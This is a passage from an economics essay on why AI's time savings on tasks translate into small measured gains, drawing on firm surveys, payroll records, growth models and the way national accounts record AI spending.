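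Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper. In the United States, that share did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This is what happens with complements, because people buy more computing as its price falls, but not enough to make up for the lower price. According to Inference Magazine, agriculture has similarly shrunk from 90 percent of GDP to 0.8 percent since mechanization, and the economy now consists mostly of things that are harder to automate. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

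This evidence makes a σ below 1 likely for the economy as a whole, but none of it measures how easily the tasks within an office job substitute for one another when AI does some of them. σ should also depend on how long firms have to adjust. Clients who expect a meeting with their adviser for every report this year may be happy with reports alone in five years. Estimates from short periods could therefore be too low for a ten-year forecast.

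### Bottlenecks inside a job

The elasticity describes how quantities of work combine. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) looks at quality instead. It builds on economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, the quality of the whole job is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one bad task ruins the job.

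Suppose such a job has two tasks, the worker divides the time equally, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend all the time on the other and double its quality. The job's overall quality then rises if the machine does its task more than half as well as the worker did. A firm would therefore not use a machine that is 45 percent as good as the worker, but would give the whole task to one that is 55 percent as good. This means AI can improve steadily for years with little effect on a job and then change it suddenly.

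When a machine takes over part of a job, the worker's remaining task becomes more valuable, so pay can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the widely used indices of AI exposure, which rate each task separately and add up the ratings, overstate job losses when tasks are complements.

The order of tasks matters as well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model jobs as a series of steps and find evidence that AI tends to do several neighboring steps in a row. It does fewer of a job's steps when the ones that suit it are scattered among steps that don't, probably because each handover between AI and a person takes time to explain and check. AI can therefore save very different amounts of time in two jobs with the same share of work that suits it.

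### Forecasts of economic growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and bottlenecks explain only part of the range. One of the lowest, from the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024, adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade. Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, and his estimate is small because his inputs are small. For example, AI would produce a gain of that size if it cut costs by 15 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy. Aghion and Bunel challenged some of the inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti.

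Jones and Tonetti call tasks that AI does not speed up weak links. They calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks with unlimited productivity and everything else stayed as it was. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises to:

*(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))*

When other inputs are hard to replace, even an unlimited supply of one input raises GDP by a limited amount. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and other inputs is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Cognitive work makes up perhaps a third of GDP, and at σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work by AI would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

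That last result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changes. If machines did all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it could work elsewhere. If they were as productive there as the inputs already in use, the rest of the economy would have 50 percent more inputs, and the total gain would be nearly 80 percent. But many of them would be less productive as nurses or electricians, and building new equipment for them would take years, so the actual gain would probably lie between the earlier result and this one.

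The ceiling also rises as AI learns to do more kinds of work. With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move, unlimited speedup raises output at most fourfold if it covers half of all work, and at most a hundredfold if it covers nine tenths. Most of the gain therefore comes from removing the last bottlenecks, and anyone forecasting very fast growth has to assume that few or none remain.

Some forecasts have AI replacing labor broadly. Restrepo's *Automation* (2023) describes automation as capital taking over a widening range of tasks, which lowers costs but also removes work from the people who did those tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a world economy in which a growing supply of computing power adds digital workers to tasks AI can already do and extends AI to new tasks. Users can choose how strongly AI and human work complement each other, and whether displaced workers all move to the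 remaining tasks or all leave the labor force. They can also add a fixed resource, such as land, which may limit growth even after AI does all the work. Epoch AI concedes that the simulation uses a simple, fixed list of tasks, although new kinds of work may appear as old ones disappear, and that it leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI.

Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but they expect it to take a long time. In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950. Annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at constant growth. Whether people keep a few tasks forever makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. In another simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.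 Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people remain essential to some tasks.

The weakest part of Jones and Tonetti's work is its measure of past automation. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call the measurement heroic. Their central finding is that machines' productivity in American business has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

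Korinek, Jones and colleagues worked out three scenarios for 2030, all with σ = 0.5. Without AI, GDP would grow 2 percent a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP above its path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
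| GDP growth in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

These scenarios are illustrations, with no probabilities attached. The results depend mainly on how much work people do with AI and how much it helps, and less on σ. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms that hand work to machines also add more machines. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 14 percent larger than it would be without AI. If firms found it much harder to expand their equipment, GDP would be 6.4 percent higher instead of 8.3 percent.

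The substantial scenario matches forecasts that banks and consultants made in 2023 and is close to what the American public expects. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults and ran each person's answers through the model, and the median answer implied a GDP gain of 8.6 percent. But about 30 percent of the public expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it. Inference Magazine was more optimistic in early 2025, expecting AI to raise growth by 3 to 9 percent a year in the near future, probably toward the lower end because of bottlenecks.

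Faster science adds little in the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, because physical work limits research and the benefits of new ideas take decades to build up. They consider this a lower limit, since their model leaves out some ways AI research could speed itself up.

### Where the bottleneck moves in science

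The most detailed evidence on what happens when AI speeds up only part of a process comes from scientific research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of this time back into research.

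If a week's research now takes 33 hours instead of 40, a scientist who spreads the freed hours evenly over every step should produce about 21 percent more. This is possible only if every step can expand, and the survey suggests that some can't. Many of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI has made it faster to come up with ideas and analyze data, so more ideas now wait for an experiment. The scientists also reported spending substantial time checking AI's output.

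In science, saved hours do not become equal output because scientists use AI for some kinds of work much more than others. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps much less in the laboratory. According to Anthropic's January report, people use Claude for half of the tasks in a microbiologist's job, but not for the hands-on laboratory work that takes the most time.

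Untested ideas still have value because scientists can choose the best of them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that this choice becomes the central problem when reasoning is abundant. Simulations and model runs cost money, so a research group has to decide which ideas deserve more computing long before any of them reaches a laboratory. Google's Co-Scientist generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses, but human experts still chose what to test. Better choices could raise the value of each experiment even if the number of experiments stays the same. But if AI's ideas are hard to rank, scientists will spend more of their freed time sorting them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) is mainly about validating AI-generated ideas.

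Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions, estimates how much AI could increase research output. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), AI used to its full current ability could take over 27 to 52 percent of the hours a new study requires, depending on the field. That would double research output in statistics and almost double it in computer science. If AI could do everything, output would rise 16-fold.

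The doubling is roughly what we would expect if AI did half the work and researchers put all the hours they saved into the other half. Statisticians and computer scientists can come close to that, since most of their work needs only a computer. Biologists who are waiting for cells to grow can't use their saved hours to speed up that part of the work. The half that people still do accounts for the difference between 2 and 16, so a small change in what AI can do might eventually matter more to research than a large increase in its speed.

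### What people do with the time

AI frees 16 of the adviser's 20 weekly writing hours. The effect on output depends on how the adviser uses the freed hours. The table uses σ = 0.5.

| Use of the 16 freed hours | Output | Output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| Idle time at work | unchanged | unchanged |
| Going home early | unchanged | +67% |
| More meetings | +29% | +29% |
| More reports | +67% | +67% |
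| The best mix of both | +91% | +91% |

The best mix splits the freed time almost equally between reports and meetings, at about eight hours each. Korinek and colleagues derive a similar rule for σ = 0.5, in which half of each productivity gain goes into doing more of the same task. This is why AI can make programmers much faster without greatly reducing the time they spend on programming. Putting all the freed time into meetings, which AI did not speed up, does worse because the adviser writes no more reports than before.

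Few people can choose freely from this table. An employee who finishes early may have no authority to take on other work, and a firm may need months to find new clients for an adviser with spare time. Some workers will spend the time learning the tools or reorganizing their work, which doesn't add to output now but may raise it later. Unlike most workers, scientists have a long list of research they want to do and considerable freedom to do it, so people in a call center or an accounts department may not put saved time back into their work as scientists do.

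Over longer periods, people have taken much of the gain from higher productivity as free time. American workers worked 60 to 70 hours a week in 1870 and work about 35 today, according to Inference Magazine. If AI leads to shorter weeks, workers will be better off even if GDP hardly changes.

Freed time can also mean lost jobs. In the substantial scenario from Korinek and colleagues, employment in office and professional occupations is 3.9 percent lower in 2030 than in mid-2026, and unemployment is 4.6 percent instead of 3.8. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 11.9 percent. People produce nothing while they look for work, and those who move to another occupation may earn less because their experience no longer counts.

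## What studies of firms that adopt AI find

Firms are the best place to check whether saved hours turn into output, because they record both their sales and their number of employees. If AI frees hours and people use them well, sales per employee should rise. Researchers can measure this without estimating how long each task would have taken by hand.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't overstates AI's effect, because better firms tend to adopt first. Suppose the adopters in some industry sell $240,000 per employee and the other firms $200,000. A year after the adopters buy AI, the figures are $252,000 and $208,000. The adopters are now 21 percent ahead, but they were already 20 percent ahead. A fairer method, difference-in-differences, compares the two groups' growth. The adopters grew by 5 percent and the others by 4, so the method attributes one percentage point of growth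 to AI.

Even that overstates AI's effect if the adopters would have grown faster anyway. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that larger, more productive and better-paying British firms were more likely to use AI, as were firms whose productivity had grown faster in 2025. AI may have caused some of that growth, or growing firms may have had more money to try it.

### What counts as using AI

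Estimates of how many firms use AI differ by more than a factor of ten, according to Yotzov and colleagues, mostly because researchers ask different firms different questions. The US Census Bureau asks hundreds of thousands of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) traces the results from September 2023, when 3.7 percent said yes. At the high end, the consulting firm McKinsey put the share of organizations using AI at 88 percent in 2025.

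| Survey | Date | What counted as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | September 2023 | Producing goods or services, past two weeks | 3.7% |
| Census Bureau | Late 2025, old question | Producing goods or services, past two weeks | about 10% |
| Census Bureau | December 2025, new question | Any business function, past two weeks | 18% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms | November 2025 | Any AI technology, including robots and machine learning | 78% |
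| McKinsey | 2025 | At least one business function | 88% |

The Census figure nearly doubled in November 2025, mostly because the Bureau widened the question, so a chart that joins the old and new figures overstates the growth in adoption. The firms in the December survey expected the rate to reach 21 percent within six months. The Bureau weights all firms equally, whereas Yotzov and colleagues gave American firms with more employees more weight. Weighting by employment raises their figure because larger firms are more likely to use AI.

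Neither figure gives much information about how many people at those firms use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI use at American firms, found that workers may use AI at firms that haven't adopted it, and that some firms adopt it without their workers using it. Carollo and colleagues concluded that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

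Spending gives a better idea of how deeply firms have adopted AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 finance chiefs and other senior financial executives. Among firms with at least 500 employees, the median firm planned to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026. Median spending per employee was $258 at these firms and $357 at smaller ones. The larger firms' figure is about $21 a month, roughly the price of one basic chatbot subscription.

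An hour of AI work costs about $5, so $258 a year buys about 50 human-equivalent hours, or 2.5 percent of a full-time job, before subtracting failures and checking time. Heavy users can get more from a flat subscription, but some of the money also goes to training courses and consultants. A typical firm that spends this little can't expect a large rise in output.

### Six thousand executives in four countries

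*Firm Data on AI* is the broadest survey of what AI has done for firms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues put matching questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks run three of the four surveys and recruit the executives without paying them, which helps keep out impostors. In paid online surveys of executives, impostors can make up as much as 80 percent of respondents.

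| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using some form of AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| Executives' own use, hours a week | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No effect on employment in past three years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | over 90% |
| No effect on productivity in past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Expected productivity gain, next three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

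The most common use, at 41 percent of firms, was writing text with a language model. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but only 7 percent used it for more than five hours a week. An executive's own use is weak evidence of how much the staff use AI, but a parallel survey of about 3,000 American employees found similar use, averaging 1.8 hours a week.

Executives estimated AI's effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee, by choosing a large gain, a small gain, no impact, a small loss, or a large loss. To calculate an average, Yotzov and colleagues counted small effects, meaning those under 5 percent, as 2.5 percent and large ones as 7.5 percent. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports an average gain of 0.29 percent over three years. The average effect on employment was close to zero, with tiny losses in Britain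 and the United States and tiny gains in Germany and Australia.

The 0.29 percent average is imprecise because an executive whose firm has gained half a percent may well choose "no impact", since a change that small is hard to notice amid ordinary swings in sales. If every firm that reported no impact had gained 1 percent, the true average would be about 1.2 percent. The survey is good evidence that large gains were rare by the start of 2026, but weak evidence about whether small ones were common.

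In February 2026, Yotzov and colleagues reported as their main result that over 80 percent of firms said they had seen no impact on either employment or productivity. In the March revision, they put the share at nine in ten. The February figure probably counts firms with no effect of either kind, while the March figure treats the two outcomes separately. Both can be true of the same answers. If just under 10 percent of firms saw an effect on employment and 11 percent saw one on productivity, between 79 and 89 percent saw neither, depending on how many saw both.

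The executives were more hopeful about the next three years, expecting AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, which implies about 0.8 percent more output. The expected job losses come to about 1.75 million across the four countries. British firms that expected to cut jobs said about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Even so, 60 percent of all the executives expected no effect on productivity, and the average expected gain is less than half a percentage point a year.

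These forecasts deserve some weight, because executives on the same panels have predicted their own sales reasonably well. In one comparison, a firm that forecast 10 percentage points more sales growth than another typically grew about 5 points more, so the sales forecasts were informative but exaggerated the differences between firms. AI's effect is also harder to predict than next year's sales, because the technology changes every few months. Between early 2025 and the following winter, British executives raised their three-year estimate of the productivity gain from 1.5 to 1.9 percent.

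Employees in the American survey thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years, while American executives expected a fall of 1.2 percent.

### What finance chiefs perceive and what revenue implies

Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity in two ways. They asked executives directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. If an executive says that AI raised revenue by 1 percent and cut employment by 0.2 percent, the implied gain in revenue per worker is 1.2 percent.

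For 2025, the executives perceived an average gain of 1.8 percent, but their answers on revenue and employment implied only 0.6 percent. For 2026, they expected 3.0 percent when asked directly, while their answers on revenue and employment implied 1.8 percent. The 2026 figures are forecasts, since the main survey ran in November and December 2025, according to an earlier report on the same research, the Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026).

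Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, described this as a gap between what executives perceived and what researchers could measure from indicators such as company revenue. This description makes the smaller number sound more reliable than it is, because the revenue figures also came from executives' opinions, not from the firms' accounts. An executive who misjudges AI's effect on output per worker may misjudge its effect on revenue too.

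Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delay, along with quality improvements that have not yet raised revenue. Staff spend time learning and experimenting before the firm earns anything from it. The researchers point out that the gains executives perceived in 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026 in all four broad sectors they studied, as if revenue followed about a year later. But the 2026 gains were still expectations when the executives reported them, so the pattern is equally consistent with executives overestimating their current gains and expecting revenue to catch up.

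Lower prices could also explain part of the gap. For example, if prices fell at the imaginary office that wrote market reports, an executive there could correctly report that output per worker had gone up and revenue had not.

The finance chiefs also gave their reasons for investing in AI. Firms that rated product development as a very important reason had implied productivity gains about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than firms that didn't, and the same was true of reaching or serving customers better. Firms that invested mainly to cut labor costs did no better than the rest. The difference may reflect a real advantage of using AI to make better products, but a measure that starts from revenue is bound to favor gains in sales. Some of those sales may come from competitors. If one travel agency uses AI to answer inquiries faster and takes customers from another, its revenue per worker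 rises while the country sells as many holidays as before.

Firms that spent on AI reported larger gains than firms that didn't, but among the spenders, spending more made only a modest difference. If AI labor added to output in proportion to the amount bought, we would expect heavier spenders to report much larger gains than lighter ones. One explanation is that the first subscriptions go to the people and tasks that benefit most. Another is that well-run firms are more likely both to buy AI and to do well.

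The finance chiefs expected AI to cut American jobs by about 500,000 in 2026, less than 0.4 percent of the workforce. Large firms expected to lose staff, while small firms expected to add a few.

Companies talk about AI far more than their results justify. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, reported that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reviewed 490,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and found that the surge in AI productivity appeared only in executives' statements.

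### Payroll and production records

Official records of pay and hours don't depend on people's opinions. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses Danish records, which are unusually good for this because Statistics Denmark can link a person's survey answers to their monthly pay, hours and occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect early, including accounting, software development, journalism and teaching.

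Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used one at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged their use, supplied a chatbot and trained people on it, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent used one daily. In those workplaces, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours changed for people who used chatbots and similar people who didn't, from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They estimated an average effect of zero on earnings, hours and hourly wages, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. The result held for daily users, for people who reported large time savings, and in each of the 11 occupations studied. Workplaces that promoted chatbots also hired, dismissed and paid people much as other workplaces did.

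The Danish data do not establish that AI fails to raise productivity, though the result is often read that way. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only through 2022, so they could not test whether adopters sold more. Recorded hours would not fall if people stayed at work and did something else with the time they saved, and 85 percent of users said they moved saved time to other tasks in their job. Pay would not rise if the employer or its customers kept the gain.

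A 2 percent limit on the pay effect is also consistent with substantial time savings. American users of generative AI saved about 5.4 percent of their work hours in November 2024. If Danish users saved as much and received a third of those savings as higher pay, their earnings would have risen by 1.8 percent, which the study could not have distinguished from zero.

About 8 percent of users took on new tasks because of chatbots at workplaces with no AI initiative, and about 17 percent did where the employer had one. The new tasks included checking AI output, so some of the time that workers reported saving went into work that AI had created. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but they were too few to change average earnings. An earlier version of the study was titled *Large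 Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, and the new title shifts the emphasis from the missing effect on pay to the changes in people's work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used ADP payroll data to estimate in 2025 that generative AI had cut employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations by 16 percent relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at those that hadn't, so something other than adoption by the employer seems to explain it there. The American estimate could still be right about the United States, or about firms that hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to improve.

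The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent reported no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease, according to Tabarrok. The answers two years earlier were nearly the same. Bonney and colleagues likewise found that only 2 percent of firms reported cutting jobs. However, employment tended to fall at firms that had built AI into business functions such as marketing or had invested in it for their operations, but not at firms whose workers only used it for tasks. Firms that used AI more broadly also performed better, but this could be because better firms adopted more of it.

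Two studies try to account for the fact that firms choose whether to adopt AI, and both contradict the near-zero result. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI lost productivity and profit at first, and most of the losses were at older businesses. Factories that had adopted before 2017 later grew faster, but this finding excludes adopters that went out of business. Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of the same early dip, the productivity J-curve, in their Danish workplaces. But the manufacturers were using AI in production, years before ChatGPT, and a chatbot subscription does not disrupt an office the way a new production system disrupts a factory.

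The European study found the largest gain. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, linked survey answers to company accounts for more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Because firms that adopt AI may already be stronger than those that don't, they used the adoption rate of similar American firms to predict whether each European firm would adopt it. They estimated that AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent, mostly at medium-sized and large firms, with no loss of jobs.

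That estimate depends on American adoption rates affecting European firms' productivity only through AI. If the kinds of firms that adopted AI in America also tended to buy better software or enjoy strong demand on both continents, the method would attribute the effects of those advantages to AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, dividing the executives' average gain of 0.29 percent by the 69 percent of firms that use AI gives about 0.4 percent for each adopter, a tenth of the European estimate.

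### Interviews at 58 companies

Surveys with fixed answers can't explain why a tool that works fails to change a firm's results. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, researchers held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. They found few layoffs but less hiring, and interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs and workplaces around AI. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety, from hedge funds to trucking firms, so their answers don't represent the whole economy. The sample also leaves out firms that tried AI and gave up on it, because all the companies are Anthropic's customers.

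The Chinese technology site 虎嗅's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) also reports that, among uses with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs and only 7 percent directly benefited employees. Two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and one startup said it would need four times as many staff without it. Only two companies had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off.

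Nine companies had cut outsourcing, in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. *Firm Data on AI* measures sales per employee, which does not reflect such savings. Suppose a firm with 100 employees has sales of $20 million a year and value added of $12 million, and AI lets it spend $500,000 less on contractors. Its sales per employee stay at $200,000, so an executive could truthfully report no effect on that measure, but its value added per employee rises from $120,000 to $125,000, or about 4 percent. GDP does not rise until the contractors find other work, because they have lost as much value added as the firm has gained.

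Evidence from freelancing suggests this effect could be large in some trades. Teutloff and colleagues, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, estimated that ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50 percent and raised demand for machine learning programming by 24 percent, changes that a survey of a firm's own staff would miss.

Some employees don't tell management how much time AI saves them. One executive in the interviews discovered that employees were doing this because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Their recorded hours and output both stay the same, so no record shows the gain. An executive who doesn't know about the saved time will report that AI has had no effect, which is correct for the firm's output.

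Other savings create work for colleagues. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that an enthusiastic user sends to the IT department. The instructions take seconds to write but can take a quarter of an hour to understand. At one company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. These cases resemble the unfinished work that desk workers complained about in the earlier survey.

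According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), some of the 58 companies Anthropic interviewed built working automated systems and then shelved them because staff resisted, the work was unevenly divided or nothing else in the firm had changed to support the system. One law firm went back to its old procedure. Another firm's operations director planned to build a hiring dashboard with AI instead of buying one, but abandoned the idea after working out the cost, because the dashboard would have been quick to build but somebody would have had to maintain it.

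These accounts can show how a saving gets lost, but not how often this happens. But the interviews include failures, which are rare in the case studies that AI companies publish. They also describe firms that depend far less on AI than Anthropic, where agents ran six hours for every hour an employee worked.

### How a large saving on a task becomes a small gain for the firm

In a hypothetical firm, 100 employees each work 40 hours a week. Forty of them use AI on tasks that used to take each of them four hours a week, and it cuts that time by 40 percent, the same saving professionals made in the 2023 writing experiment. Each user saves 1.6 hours, so the firm saves 64 hours out of 4,000, or 1.6 percent. If half of that time goes into work that customers pay for, sales per employee rise by about 0.8 percent.

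The survey data give much the same answer. American employees spend an average of about 1.8 hours a week using AI, counting those who never use it. In the worker survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, each hour with AI saved about 21 minutes. That comes to 38 minutes a week, again about 1.6 percent of working time. Spread over the three years that the executives were asked about, a 0.8 percent gain in sales is less than 0.3 percent a year, which many executives would round to zero.

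More intensive users could still gain much more. If every employee used AI on half of their work and saved 40 percent of the time on that work, the same firm would free 20 percent of its hours. The near-zero averages therefore mostly reflect shallow use and provide little evidence about firms that reorganize around AI. Even at those firms, the gain depends on whether a bottleneck keeps the freed hours from raising output.

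Saving time with AI can also lead to longer hours. Bove describes a *Harvard Business Review* study of 200 employees at an American technology company, who finished tasks faster with AI, put the saved time into other work and took fewer breaks. Most ended up working more. Their output may have risen, which would raise sales per employee, but output per hour would have risen by less.

The Danish data end in December 2024, and the executives answered *Firm Data on AI* by January 2026, so neither study covers the most recent changes in AI use. Google's API traffic has roughly doubled since early 2026, and agents now do work that chatbots could not do when the executives answered. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year, which should show whether the executives' forecast of 1.4 percent is proving accurate.

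Even if it is, researchers may struggle to detect it in company accounts. Growth in sales per employee could plausibly differs between firms with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, since some lose a big customer and others win one. Researchers would then need about 3,500 adopters and as many similar firms without AI to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent gain from AI. A 4 percent gain would need only about 220 of each. An effect as large as the European estimate should therefore show up repeatedly in studies of ordinary size, but a gain of less than 1 percent could go undetected even in a study of thousands of firms.

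## How national accounts record AI use

A firm's spending on inference doesn't raise GDP by itself. Statisticians treat inference that a business buys as an intermediate input, so they subtract its cost from sales when they calculate the firm's value added.

Suppose a law firm buys nothing from other businesses and writes contracts for $1,000 each, so each contract adds $1,000 to GDP. The firm then starts buying $50 of inference for each contract and still charges $1,000. Its value added per contract falls to $950, while that of the AI provider and its suppliers rises by $50, so GDP is unchanged. Even if the AI wrote most of the contract, the national accounts would record only a $50 shift in income from the law firm to the provider and its suppliers.

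Whether anything more appears depends on what else changes at the firm. Suppose a contract used to take ten hours.

| What else changes | Recorded real output | Hours | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 | 10 | unchanged |
| The lawyers finish in eight hours and go home | $1,000 | 8 | +25% |
| The firm sells 10% more work in the same hours | $1,100 | 10 | +10% |
| The contract is 10% better, and the price index reflects it | $1,100 | 10 | +10% |
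| The contract is 10% better, and the price index misses it | $1,000 | 10 | unchanged |
| The firm bills $100 an hour and finishes in eight hours, and the price index follows the hourly rate | $800 | 8 | unchanged |

In the last row, the client gets the same contract for $200 less. If statisticians tracked the price of a contract, they would correctly record a lower price and unchanged output. If they track the hourly rate, which hasn't changed, they record a fall in output that matches the fall in hours, so the gain does not appear in the accounts.

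Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP, work through a similar case in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In their example, a software company pays $25 for a three-month license to an AI code generator and uses it to write a program that it sells for $100. The AI provider's value added is $25 and the software company's is $75, so GDP rises by $100. The economists warn against treating the $25 as the AI's contribution, because any gain in the programmers' productivity would be part of the software company's profits, and nobody could separate it from the rest.

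AI companies can grow very fast without much effect on GDP, because their sales to other businesses reduce those customers' value added. According to Carollo and colleagues, the firms that make AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output, which is its total sales before statisticians subtract intermediate inputs.

If the law firm is in London and the AI provider is in California, the $50 counts as a British import, so each contract adds $50 less to British GDP than before and $50 more to American GDP.

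### Households, investment and imports

A household that pays $20 a month for a chatbot is a final user, so its $240 a year counts as consumption. A household on the free plan adds nothing to consumption, even if it uses the chatbot just as much. The electricity the provider buys to serve free users is an intermediate input with no matching sale. If advertisers pay for the service, their payments are intermediate inputs as well. Free AI can lower GDP. If someone who used to pay a lawyer $200 for a will now gets one from a free chatbot, consumption falls by $200 until they spend the money on something else.

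When a business buys something it will use for more than a year, the purchase counts as investment, which is part of GDP. In another of BEA's examples, a telephone company pays a software firm $100 for a customer service application with AI in it, and GDP rises by $100. If the company develops the application itself, statisticians count $50 of research and $50 of software as investment, which again adds $100 to GDP.

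Training a model is research and development, so statisticians count the spending on it as investment too. Software that a company develops for its own use has no sale price, so they value it at what it cost to make. Strassner's *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts* confirms that the new international rules keep this approach for AI. A training run that costs $1 billion therefore adds about $1 billion to GDP, however useful the model turns out to be. Chip time used to answer a law firm's question cancels out in GDP because it is an intermediate input to the firm's services.

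Chips also count as investment, but GDP excludes imports. If a cloud company imports a chip for $30,000, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, and GDP doesn't change. The chip adds to GDP only later, through the services sold with it. In the third quarter of 2026, American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software added about as much to that growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. The calculation leaves out the construction of data centers and power plants, which uses much more domestic labor.

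Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1 percent annual growth rate, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). They had to infer this from broader categories of investment and trade. Like Furman's estimates, theirs measures the building of AI capacity, not its use.

### Deflators

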